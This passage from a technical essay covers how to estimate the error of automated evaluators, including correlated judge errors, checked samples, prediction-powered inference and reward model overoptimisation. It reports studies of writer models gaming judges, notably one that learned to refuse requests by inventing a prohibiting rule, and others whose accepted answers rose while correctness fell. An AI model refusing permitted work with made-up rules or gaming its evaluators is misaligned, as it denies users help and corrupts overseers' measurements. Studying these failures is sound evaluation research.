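In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a general version that allows each judge different error rates on "yes" and "no" cases. It uses the current estimates of those rates to estimate how likely each verdict is to be right, then uses these probabilities to re-estimate the rates, and repeats. Statisticians call this a latent class model because the true answer is a class that nobody observes. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) proves that its method's estimates approach the true accuracies as cases accumulate, again assuming independence. Without that assumption, there are more unknowns than equations. *Agreement Rate Initialized Maximum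 Likelihood Estimator for Ensemble Classifier Aggregation* (2018) notes that 13 classifiers have 8,191 separate and joint error rates, and it assumes independence to reduce them to 13.

The verdicts of two judges alone are not enough to determine their error rates. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, counts five unknowns (two error rates for each judge and the share of "yes" cases), while a table of the judges' joint verdicts gives only three independent numbers. Hui and Walter (1980) solved this by using two populations with different shares of "yes" cases but the same error rates, which gives six independent numbers for six unknowns.

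Spencer describes an application to 411 American trials from the 1950s, with burglary and car theft cases as the two populations. Both the jury and the judge had given a verdict in each trial. The model estimated that juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants and that judges convicted 0% of innocent ones, but the standard error of the second estimate was 40 percentage points. Spencer also doubts that the error rates were constant, since some cases have much stronger evidence than others. The same objection would apply to a chess developer who used openings and endgames as the two populations.

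### What medical statistics found

Medical researchers have sometimes been able to check latent class estimates against a near-certain diagnosis. Spencer reports the results for three hearing tests given to 666 people.

| Error rate | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, model's estimate | 12.9% | 13.3% | 31.2% |
| False positives, true rate | 40.1% | 36.0% | 53.7% |
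| False negatives, model's estimate | 15.9% | 23.8% | 10.2% |
| False negatives, true rate | 33.6% | 37.5% | 24.9% |

The model underestimated all six rates. Building on a 1988 result by Uebersax, Spencer explains that such a model in effect defines the hidden class to make the tests look as accurate as possible. If all three tests wrongly indicate hearing loss in the same person, the model probably classifies that person as having hearing loss.

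Allowing for dependence in the model does not reliably solve the problem. According to a National Institutes of Health summary, a 2004 paper by Albert and Dodd found that the estimates depend on which kind of dependence the analyst assumes, and that the data can hardly ever show which assumption is right. In their later work, knowing the truth for even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to that choice. *Latent Class Analysis*, a simulation study for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that when the disease is rare and the models fit poorly, their estimates are unreliable even if several models agree. The harm is not always great, however, and *Effects of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic test performance* is less critical of models that assume independence.

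Measures of consistency can't replace correct labels. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct labels, so an error-free judge would have looked no more reliable. Only by comparing the verdicts with the correct labels could one see that the judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing but rejected just 0.1% of those that were present.

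### Ten verdicts from one model

A developer with only one language-model judge might ask it for ten verdicts on each case and treat them as ten judges. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested this with seven open models, 250 answers to reasoning questions and 52,500 verdicts. The models often repeated the same mistake on the same answer. If two verdicts on a case have correlation ρ, then N verdicts carry as much information as

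N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, with ρ of about 0.72, ten verdicts were worth 1.34 independent ones, and no number of verdicts could be worth more than 1.39. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81.

The usual latent class model treats the number of acceptances as binomial, like the number of heads in ten coin tosses. A judge that is merely unreliable would then accept some wrong answers four times out of ten and others six times. When nearly all counts are 0 or 10, the model's estimate of the judge's error rate is close to zero. The estimated total error rate (false acceptances plus false rejections) was too low in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set, typically by 31 percentage points. The 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained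 the true value.

Zhang and Martinez replace the binomial with a beta-binomial distribution. Each case gets its own probability of acceptance, drawn from one beta distribution for correct answers and another for incorrect ones, with an added parameter for the correlation. Some wrong answers can therefore be accepted almost every time. The developer needs at least five verdicts per case, because with four, two different sets of error rates can fit equally well. On the balanced questions, about 90% of the new intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the true value, but the new intervals were about twelve times as wide as the old ones, averaging 53 percentage points.

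The new model still underestimated the total error rate by about 19 percentage points in simulations where that rate was 25% and the correlation was 0.9. It also depends on the assumption that the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. This assumption was false in seven of the 42 combinations, all on the harder questions and without the answer key in the prompt, and in those cases the model ranked the answers worse than a random ordering would.

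### Language models that share mistakes

Using different models does not make errors independent either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and on rating résumés. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when those came from different companies and had different designs.

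Kim and colleagues then used single models as answer keys. Each overrated the models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company or family, and underrated the more accurate ones. In an invented example of how both happen, the judge is right on 80% of questions, and when judge and model are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
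|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Both wrong | 15% | 8% |
| Same wrong answer, counted as right | +9% | +4.8% |
| Model right and judge wrong, counted as wrong | −5% | −12% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 64% | 82.8% |

The weaker model gains more points from mistakes it shares with the judge than it loses when the judge marks its correct answers wrong. The stronger model loses more than it gains, so a 30-point gap between them shrinks to about 19. A model from the judge's own family would share more of the judge's wrong answers and gain more. With yes/no verdicts, a judge and a model that are both wrong must give the same answer, so the model's error is always counted as right. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's error rates separately for each model it grades.

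### Scoring the student against a larger budget

A developer can also test the student against the same reference run with a larger budget than it had when it made the labels. Suppose the training labels come from a shallow search that is wrong on 10% of positions: 6% where a piece is about to be trapped and 4% that are fortresses. A deep search gets the trapped pieces right but still misjudges the fortresses. The student has copied four fifths of the shallow search's errors, including all the fortresses, and is wrong on 18% of positions in total.

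| Positions | Share | Student disagrees with shallow search | Student disagrees with deep search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own mistakes | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Trapped pieces, student wrong | 4% | No | Yes |
| Trapped pieces, student right | 2% | Yes | No |
| Fortresses, student wrong | 4% | No | No |
| All others | 80% | No | No |

The student disagrees with the shallow search on 12% of positions and with the deep search on 14%. Its greater disagreement with the more accurate reference suggests that it copied some of the shallow search's errors. A student with independent errors and a true error of 2.5% would disagree with the deep search on only 6.3% of positions. If the developer also knows that the deep search is wrong on 4% of positions, the possible range for the student's error narrows from 2–22% to 10–18%, which rules out the 2.5% estimate based on independent errors.

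The two searches disagree on 6% of positions. These are especially informative because the verdicts are yes/no, so exactly one search must be right. The student agrees with the shallow search on two thirds of them. That agreement is not always an error, because the deeper search is occasionally wrong, as in the endings where Leela's searches overturned a correct first choice.

The fortresses go unnoticed, as in the earlier comparison of two budgets. The dental comparison was stronger in this respect because a three-dimensional scan contains information that the X-ray lacks, though even the scan missed about a tenth of the disease. Replacing the reference with a stronger language model from another company may help less than expected, because the most accurate models also share the most errors. To find the 4% that the student and both searches all get wrong, the developer needs verdicts from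 a source without the same weakness, such as a tablebase or cases checked by hand.

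## Measuring the true error with a small checked sample

A developer can estimate the student's true error from a checked sample, which is a set of a few hundred cases with verdicts more reliable than the reference's.

| Source | What it covers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tablebase | Chess positions with up to seven pieces | Its verdicts are exact, but error rates in small endings may not hold in the middlegame. |
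| Very long search with a different engine | Any position | It may misjudge the same fortresses as the reference. |
| Final outcome | Any position from a finished game | The result also depends on later mistakes, and all positions from a game share it. |
| Answer that a program can check | Calculations, formal proofs, code with tests | A right answer can follow from a wrong step, tests can miss faults, and the answer key can be wrong. |
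| Human experts | Almost anything | They are expensive and make mistakes, especially on hard cases. |

A developer can combine these sources, for example by using tablebases for small endings and long searches for everything else. Whatever the source, the check must not depend on the student's verdict, because an expert who knows that the student and reference agree may approve the case without much thought. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) states that the standard used to judge a new medical test must ignore that test's result.

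### Checking only the disagreements

Suppose the student and the reference give yes/no verdicts on 1,000 cases and disagree on 120. The developer checks all 120 and finds the student wrong in 80 and the reference wrong in 40. On each of the other 880 cases, they are either both right or both wrong. The student therefore makes 40 more errors than the reference, and its error rate is 4 percentage points higher, however many errors they share.

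These checks show which of the two is better, but not how often either is wrong. The error rates are 8% and 4% if all 880 agreements are right, and 96% and 92% if all are wrong.

Medical researchers made the mistake of assuming that results were correct whenever two tests agreed when they evaluated DNA-amplification tests for chlamydia. They compared the new tests with culture, in which bacteria are grown from a patient's sample. Amplification detects infections that culture misses, so some of its apparent false alarms were real infections. Many researchers therefore used a method that became known as discrepant analysis: they ran a further test only on patients whose two results differed, and used it to revise the new test's scores.

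In an invented example, culture is positive for 100 patients, and a new test detects 90 of them. Culture is negative for another 900, and the new test is positive for 20 of those. Judged against culture, the new test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97.8%. Researchers then retest those 20 patients and find that 15 are infected. The measured sensitivity rises to 105/115, or 91.3%, and the measured specificity to 880/885, or 99.4%. But if both tests missed another 30 infections among the 880 patients with two negative results, the true sensitivity is 105/145, or 72.4%.

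Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, called the method biased and unscientific. According to the FDA's 2003 draft guidance, resolving the disagreements with a perfect test shows which of the two tests is right more often, but gives no valid estimate of sensitivity or specificity. The FDA also wrote that repeating one of the original tests provides no useful information about performance. By the same reasoning, rerunning the reference at the same budget cannot settle its disagreements with the student.

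Investigating disagreements still helps explain why they occur. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for joint infections, investigated the disagreements and reported the findings without recalculating the test's performance.

### Adding a random sample of the agreements

To estimate the error rates themselves, the developer also has to check some agreements. The FDA suggests checking all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. Suppose the developer checks 200 of the 880 agreements and finds 18 (9%) wrong. That implies about 79 shared errors among all 880.

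| | Cases | Checked | Student wrong | Reference wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 120 | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| Agreements | 880 | 200 | about 79 | about 79 |
| Total | 1,000 | 320 | 159 (15.9%) | 119 (11.9%) |

Scaling up the 18 errors is essential. The checks found 98 student errors in 320 cases, but that raw rate of 30.6% is almost twice the right estimate because disagreements make up 37.5% of the checked cases and only 12% of all cases. The FDA warns that simple formulas give biased results for this design.

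For these 1,000 cases, the only uncertain number is the 9%. The standard error of the student's error rate is

0.88 × √(0.09 × 0.91/200 × (1 − 200/880)) = 1.6 percentage points.

The last factor accounts for the developer having already checked 200 of the 880 agreements. The 95% interval is about 3.1 points either way, or roughly 13% to 19% for the student and 9% to 15% for the reference. The gap between them remains exactly 4 points because each shared error raises both rates equally.

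If the 1,000 cases are a random sample of the cases the student will be used on, the student's interval widens to about 12% to 20%, and the gap becomes 4 points plus or minus 2.1.

Checking 320 cases chosen entirely at random would have measured the student's error on the 1,000 cases almost as well, to within 3.3 points instead of 3.1. But it would have measured the gap between the student's error and the reference's only to within 3.1 points. Checking every disagreement therefore mainly helps to compare the student with the reference.

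### Which extra checks narrow the interval most

Since the developer has checked all the disagreements, only further checks of agreements can improve the estimate for these 1,000 cases. Some agreements are more informative to check than others. Suppose 220 of the 880 agreements are blocked positions, and the developer found 15 errors in the 50 of these that were checked (30%) and 3 errors in 150 checks of the other 660 (2%). Estimating the two groups separately leaves the total at 79 shared errors but narrows the interval slightly, from 3.1 points either way to 2.8. The next table shows what 100 more checks would do if the error rates stayed the same.

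| Use of 100 extra checks | Interval for the student's error |
|---|---|
| None | ±2.8 points |
| Other agreements only | ±2.6 points |
| Spread in proportion to group size | ±2.1 points |
| Blocked positions only | ±1.6 points |

Neyman allocation makes the number of checks in each group proportional to the group's size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is its error rate. That product is 101 for the blocked positions and 92 for the others, so the groups should get about the same number of checks even though one is three times as large. The developer first needs a small pilot sample to estimate the error rates.

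These rates don't always vary enough to matter. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) grouped a model's answers by the model's confidence in them. With 200 checks, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 points when every group got the same number of checks, 2.46 when the number was proportional to group size, and 2.41 with Neyman allocation based on the true rates. Equal numbers did badly because most answers fell into a few groups.

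Software can also suggest which agreements to check. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, studied panels of language-model judges whose majority verdict was wrong on 19% to 37% of items across five benchmarks. They built a risk score from the judges' confidence, their consistency with one another and, where available, how much their verdicts shifted after changes such as swapping the order of the answers. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice knowledge questions, the panel was wrong on 23% of all items but only 6% of the half with the lowest risk scores. The score can guide the checks, but some low-risk cases still need checking because judges who confidently share a mistake can receive low risk scores.

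### Prediction-powered inference

Disagreement with the reference costs almost nothing to measure, so the developer can measure it on far more cases than anyone could check. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small checked sample with a program's predictions for other cases, and their intervals are valid without assumptions about the program. If the prediction is that the student is wrong whenever it disagrees with the reference, the estimate is

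student's error rate on checked cases + λ × (disagreement rate on unchecked cases − disagreement rate on checked cases).

The original method sets λ to 1. Setting it to 0 ignores the unchecked cases. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are biased. *PPI++* (2023) chooses λ automatically based on how good the predictions are.

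Suppose the developer checks 300 random cases. The student is wrong on 51 of them (17%) and disagrees with the reference on 42 (14%). On 10,000 unchecked cases, it disagrees on 12%. The student is often wrong when it disagrees with the reference, and the checked sample happens to contain too many disagreements, so 17% is probably too high. With λ = 1, the estimate is 17 + (12 − 14) = 15%.

When verdicts are yes/no and there are many unchecked cases, the best λ is the student's error rate on disagreements minus its error rate on agreements. If the student is wrong on 28 of the 42 disagreements and 23 of the 258 agreements, λ is about 0.58 and the estimate is 15.8%. The developer would get the same estimate by weighting the two error rates by the shares of disagreements (12%) and agreements (88%), as in the 1,000-case procedure.

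The next table uses the earlier example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, when half of the model's answers are correct. The developer has 200 human labels and unlimited judge verdicts.

| Method | 95% interval for the model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | 41% to 59% |
| Human labels only | 43% to 57% |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 44% to 56% |
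| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 44.5% to 55.5% |

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the correction for sensitivity and specificity. With the best λ, it matches the most efficient estimator possible for yes/no verdicts. With few checked cases, however, estimating λ adds uncertainty.

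Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, still prefer to estimate the judge's error rates when testing whether a model's failure rate is below a safety limit. They accept a less powerful test in exchange for knowing what kinds of mistake the judge makes. Their test would be much more powerful if the developer knew these rates exactly instead of estimating them from a small sample.

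### How many checks the unchecked cases can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that the cheap verdicts can make each check worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

ordinary checks, where ρ is the correlation between the true scores and the cheap ones. This applies to every unbiased method that uses yes/no scores from random samples, without modelling the individual cases. If the judge is right no more often than the model it evaluates, ρ² is at most one half. The judge can then at best halve the number of checks, however many verdicts it gives.

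Such a judge helps only a little. Suppose the model and the judge are each wrong on 10% of yes/no questions, independently of each other. The judge then marks 18% of the model's answers as wrong, and half of those are actually right. With the judge's marks, a checked sample estimates the model's error rate about as precisely as a sample 1.6 times as large would without them.

A student usually makes more mistakes than its reference, which raises the limit. If the reference makes ε times as many mistakes as the student, the limit is 2/ε. In the 1,000-case example, ε is 11.9/15.9, so the limit is about 2.7. But ρ² is only 0.26, so each check is worth about 1.36 ordinary ones. If the student and reference made their mistakes independently, with their error rates unchanged, each check would be worth 1.74. So when a student copies its reference's errors, the reference also becomes less useful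 for measuring the student.

A judge can agree with the truth most of the time without reducing the number of checks needed. If a model is right 95% of the time and a judge accepts 95% of its answers at random, the judge is right 90.5% of the time, but its verdicts do not replace any checks. On MMLU and MT-Bench, a test of chatbot responses, Dorner and colleagues found that yes/no judge verdicts cut the number of checks needed by less than half, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Larger reductions are possible when judging is much easier than doing the task.

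Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairs of a model and a judge on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Only six pairs needed fewer human labels with the judge than without it. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. However, they used the correction for sensitivity and specificity, so their results show that this method is weak more than that the judges are useless.

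A developer should account for these limits when deciding how many checks to run. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for choosing that number and warns that treating predictions as correct labels leads to samples that are too small.

### When error rates don't carry over

A judge's error rates measured on one system can be wrong for another. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, explain why this matters for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. They cite an analysis in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes when the agent took few actions but only 18% to 48% when it took many. The number of actions may not be the cause, but reusing the old error rates would give too low a score to an agent that takes more actions.

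Suppose a developer measures the judge in the table above at 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, then uses it on a new agent for which it accepts only 60% of successes and still accepts 30% of failures. If the agent succeeds on half of its tasks, the judge accepts 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 45% of its attempts. The correction still uses the 90% sensitivity, so it gives an estimated success rate of (0.45 − 0.3)/0.6 = 25%, half the true rate.

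In simulations with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that reusing the judge's average error rates never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Measuring these rates separately for 48 kinds of task and behaviour helped, but with 4,800 labels the typical error was still 7.7 points. Checking a random 12% of the new agent's own results reduced the error to about 2 points. Taking a majority of repeated verdicts from the same judge does not reliably help.

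In chess, error rates measured on positions from games may not hold for the stranger positions inside a search tree, so the developer should draw the checked sample from the positions the student will score. A new student also needs new estimates, because it may share different errors with the reference. The developer can reuse the old checks if their weights were kept and the new student did not train on the checked cases. In the 1,000-case example, each checked disagreement counts once and each checked agreement counts 4.4 times (880/200).

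The developer should also fix the number of checks in advance. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every case, and the intervals all contained the true value in only 53.5% of runs. They offer an interval that remains valid however often the developer recalculates it, but it is wider.

### Errors in the checks

Even a low error rate among the checkers matters when true errors are rare. Suppose the student and reference are right on all 880 verdicts where they agree, but the expert wrongly rejects 2% of correct verdicts. The expert will report about 4 errors in 200 checks. Scaled up to all 880 agreements, that adds nearly 18 false errors to the student's total, or 1.8 percentage points. More checks by the same expert will make the estimate more precise but won't remove this bias.

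Choi and colleagues show that the correction for sensitivity and specificity also works for a human checker whose own error rates are known. Measuring those rates requires some cases with verdicts more reliable than the checker's, and the number of these cases limits the precision of the final estimate. If the 2% was measured on 100 such cases, its standard error is 1.4 percentage points, and adding more ordinary checks won't reduce it.

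As before, the correction fails if the errors depend on the kind of position, so it cannot fix the labels from a long search that scores every fortress as a win.

Sometimes another model labels part of the checked sample. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) evaluates code-quality judges on 54 directories of code. Human experts scored only 15 of them, and a model calibrated against the experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with that model.

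### Reporting errors by kind of case

An average error rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose that 30 of the 120 disagreements in the 1,000-case example are blocked positions, and that the student is wrong in 24 of these and the reference in 6. Combining these disagreements with the agreements gives the following error rates.

| | Cases | Student's error | Reference's error |
|---|---|---|---|
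| Blocked positions | 250 | 36% | 29% |
| Other positions | 750 | 9% | 6% |
| All positions | 1,000 | 16% | 12% |

Even this table can miss errors in a smaller category. If 12 of the blocked positions are fortresses that both student and reference always get wrong, they add only 1.2 points to the average error. The 50 checks of blocked agreements would include about three of them, too few to measure their error rate with any precision. The students that stopped naming the capitals of former states were failing on a similarly small category. A developer who suspects such a weakness should check every available case in that category.

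Finding no errors in a small category is also weak evidence that its error rate is low. If 20 random checks find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, and it takes about 300 checks without an error to lower that limit to 1%. The FDA draft recommends reporting results for each relevant category with intervals, and as fractions as well as percentages. The fractions show whether an error rate of 0% means 0/20 or 0/300.

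## Using the evaluator to select outputs and to label the next round

When a developer uses a student's scores to choose between outputs, the student's error is higher than its error rate on ordinary cases suggests. An output can score highly because it is good or because the student overrates it, so overrated outputs are more common among the top scorers than in a random sample. The same bias arises when a search takes the best of several noisy scores.

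### Picking the best of several outputs

Best-of-n selection generalises the earlier best-of-8 test. The student scores n answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the answers' true quality and the student's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is the sum of the two, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 16 standard normal values averages about 1.77, so the highest of 16 scores averages about 1.77 × √2 ≈ 2.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average the chosen answer has a true quality of about 1.25 and the student's score is about 1.25 too high.

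Rechecking the chosen answer with the reference reveals only part of the overrating. Suppose half of the variance in the student's error is its own and the other half is copied from the reference, which makes no other errors. The reference then scores the answer at about 1.87, which reveals the student's own error of 0.62 but not the 0.62 copied from the reference.

| Answers to choose from | Student's score for its choice | Reference's score | True quality |
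|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.09 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 3.44 | 2.29 |

In this model, adding candidates always improves the chosen answer on average, although the overrating grows too. Rare, very large errors can reverse that improvement. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a true quality of −1 but contains something that makes the student score it above everything else. With 16 candidates, such an answer appears 1.6% of the time, and the average quality of the chosen answer is still 1.21. With 1,000 candidates, it appears 63% of the time, and the average quality falls to 0.21.

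### Reward models trained on a larger model's labels

A reward model is a student that scores a language model's answers. Developers use it for best-of-n selection or for reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to write answers that score higher. Too much of either can make the answers worse while their scores still rise, which researchers call overoptimisation.

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained students with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. As they optimised harder against a student, the large model's score for the answers first rose and then fell, and the gap between the two scores grew.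 For best-of-n selection, the improvement in the large model's score followed

improvement = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d measures how strongly the developer selects. It is about 1.4 for 16 candidates, 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. The constants α and β depend on the student. The improvement peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that value. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger students and more labels gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs the students were hardly better than chance.

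They attribute the eventual fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better in its training examples, a student might learn to reward length and keep doing so after extra length stops helping.

The large model supplied both the labels and the final scores, so the experiment measured only the errors that students added. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, which corresponds to the shared error in the table above. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) fitted a newer law that also accounts for the amount of label data. They also treated the labels from a large model, with 70 billion parameters, as correct.

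### Students of language-model judges

Shared error is visible in an experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), reported in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reference was gpt-oss-120b, a language model that reasons before scoring an answer from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges on its scores, then used those judges' scores as the reward for training other language models, called writers here.

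| Student judge | Agreement with the reference (1 is perfect) | Reference's score for the writer |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, gives a score without reasoning | 0.88 | Rises, then falls |
| 4 billion, reasons, trained on the reference's scores only | 0.85 | Rises, then falls |
| 4 billion, reasons, trained on the reference's reasoning too | 0.86 | Keeps rising |

Agreement did not predict which judge would remain reliable in use. Larger judges that gave scores without reasoning delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

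The apparent success in the last row is misleading because one writer, Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse the request, invent a rule that prohibited it, and declare the refusal correct. Liu and colleagues found this pattern throughout the 100 examples they inspected. Rechecking with the reference would not have exposed the problem, because it still gave such answers high scores after they rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. On a separate benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this writer's answers to creative-writing prompts over a baseline model's about 90% of the time.

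The gap is easier to measure where answers can be checked exactly. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter writer model on grade-school mathematics, using fixed judges that did not see the correct answers.

| Source of the reward | Answers the judge accepts, before and after | Correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with 1.5 billion parameters | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
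| Judge with 3 billion | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Judge with 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Correct answers | | 61% → 65% |

The last row shows that this writer could improve with the same training method, so the judges' rewards were the problem. Better judges limited the damage, but none produced a detectable gain in accuracy.

Selection alone can have a similar effect. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model write 16 programs for each problem and pick the one it judged best. For a single program, the model's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests. For the best of 16, the gap was 59 points, although the share passing had risen only from 27% to 29%. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so the danger is greatest on tasks that the generator usually gets wrong.

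Judges also share weaknesses, so selecting outputs by their scores can favor worse answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 judges on a benchmark where the more attractive answer is deliberately the worse one. The judges agreed with people only 45.6% of the time on average, slightly worse than guessing.

### Putting the student inside the next reference

A developer can also use a trained student to build a stronger reference, train a new student on that reference's labels, and repeat. In chess, the student becomes the static evaluation in the search that produces the next round of labels.

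AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Braun's followed, repeatedly trained its network on its own games and used the updated network to play more. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains that search makes each new game slightly better than those already in the training data, while the oldest games drop out. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero overtook the Stockfish of the time after four hours of training. AlphaZero trained its value output on game results, which depend on the rules of chess rather than on the network's own evaluations.

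The value output could instead learn from search scores. *Understanding Training against Q as Knowledge Distillation*, a post by the Leela developer Cyanogenoid, describes this as a network learning from 800 of its own evaluations. The post recommends averaging the search score with the game result, because a network trained only on search scores can reinforce its own errors until its scores become nonsensical.

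Suppose each search wrongly adds 2 points of win percentage to its network's scores, and the next network is trained to match the result. After ten rounds, scores are 20 points too high. If unbiased game results make up a quarter of the training target, each round's bias is 0.75 × (previous bias + 2), which levels off at 6 points. If they make up half, it levels off at 2.

Stockfish's network training can form the same loop when each new network learns from searches that used the previous one. In Connor McMonigle's experience, such training becomes unstable without game results, which fits the calculation. Labels from Leela Chess Zero took Stockfish partly out of its own loop, but Leela has a loop too, because its networks generate the data used to train later ones.

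Similar loops now exist in language-model training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 serves as its own reward model and that Kimi K2 learns partly from its own critiques.

### Iterated amplification and distillation

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a loop of this kind for tasks too difficult for a person to judge, such as comparing two designs for a city's transit system. In the amplification step, the person breaks the question into smaller ones, such as what each design would cost and whom it would serve. Copies of the current student answer these, and the person combines their answers. The person and the copies together are the reference. In the distillation step, the student learns to give the combined answer directly. The improved student then helps the person with harder questions.

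At first the student answers at random, so the person can teach it only the questions they can answer without its help. Once it can answer those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person divides questions and combines answers.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic tasks, with a fixed program in place of the person. In one, the student had to work out where an item would end up after many repetitions of a shuffle of 64 items. The program divided 32 repetitions into two sets of 16, those into sets of 8, and so on. Students learned the tasks almost as quickly as with correct labels. The program divided only thousands or tens of thousands of questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples.

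In the experiments, the simplest questions, such as where a single shuffle sends an item, always received correct answers, so each chain of reasoning could end in a fact, as a chess search can end in checkmate. Real questions about transit systems often have no such endpoint. AlphaZero is rewarded for winning, but here the goal is defined only by how the person combines the answers, so the student learns the person's mistakes in judgement. The experiments did not test whether people can divide real problems well enough.

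### When further rounds correct errors

Repeated rounds of training can correct errors when the search reaches the end of the game. Suppose a 4-ply search recognises checkmates and draws, and each new student learns its labels exactly. The first round gives correct labels to positions whose result is settled within 4 plies, the second extends this to 8, and the tenth to 40. Veness and colleagues provide some evidence that learning from search can work without an outside evaluator. Their program learned only from self-play and reached master level against people online.

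Training on new cases can also correct the student's errors. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the reward-model experiment for four rounds. In each round, a large reward model labelled the writer's latest answers, and the researchers trained a new student. The student's scores moved closer to the large model's, though improvement slowed after the third round. Students trained on the labels from all rounds did best. Because the same large model supplied all the labels, more rounds could not correct its mistakes.

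### When further rounds preserve errors

If the old student and the new reference share a weakness, such as misjudging fortresses, another round of training repeats the mistake unless the new search is deep enough to establish the draw.

Adding judges may not help. When Zhou required three judges from different companies to accept an answer, the share of the writer's wrong answers that all three accepted rose with training from 41% to 73%. A fourth judge, which took no part in training, also accepted more of the writer's wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%.

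Game results could correct the fortress error only if the games reach fortresses. When defending, a program that scores a fortress as lost does not favor moves that lead to one, so self-play may produce few games that show fortresses are draws. The blind spot of strong Go programs survived their self-play training. Braun's chess program similarly got worse at endgames when its training data left out most of them. Iterated amplification has the same requirement. Christiano and colleagues note that its training questions must cover all the smaller questions that the person will ask.

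### Checks before selecting harder or starting another round

The developer should check a new sample of the outputs the student selects, because the error rate on unselected outputs no longer applies. The following invented results use 400 checked outputs per row.

| Candidates per question | Student accepts | Reference accepts | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 70% | 58% |
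| 16 | 95% | 82% | 57% |

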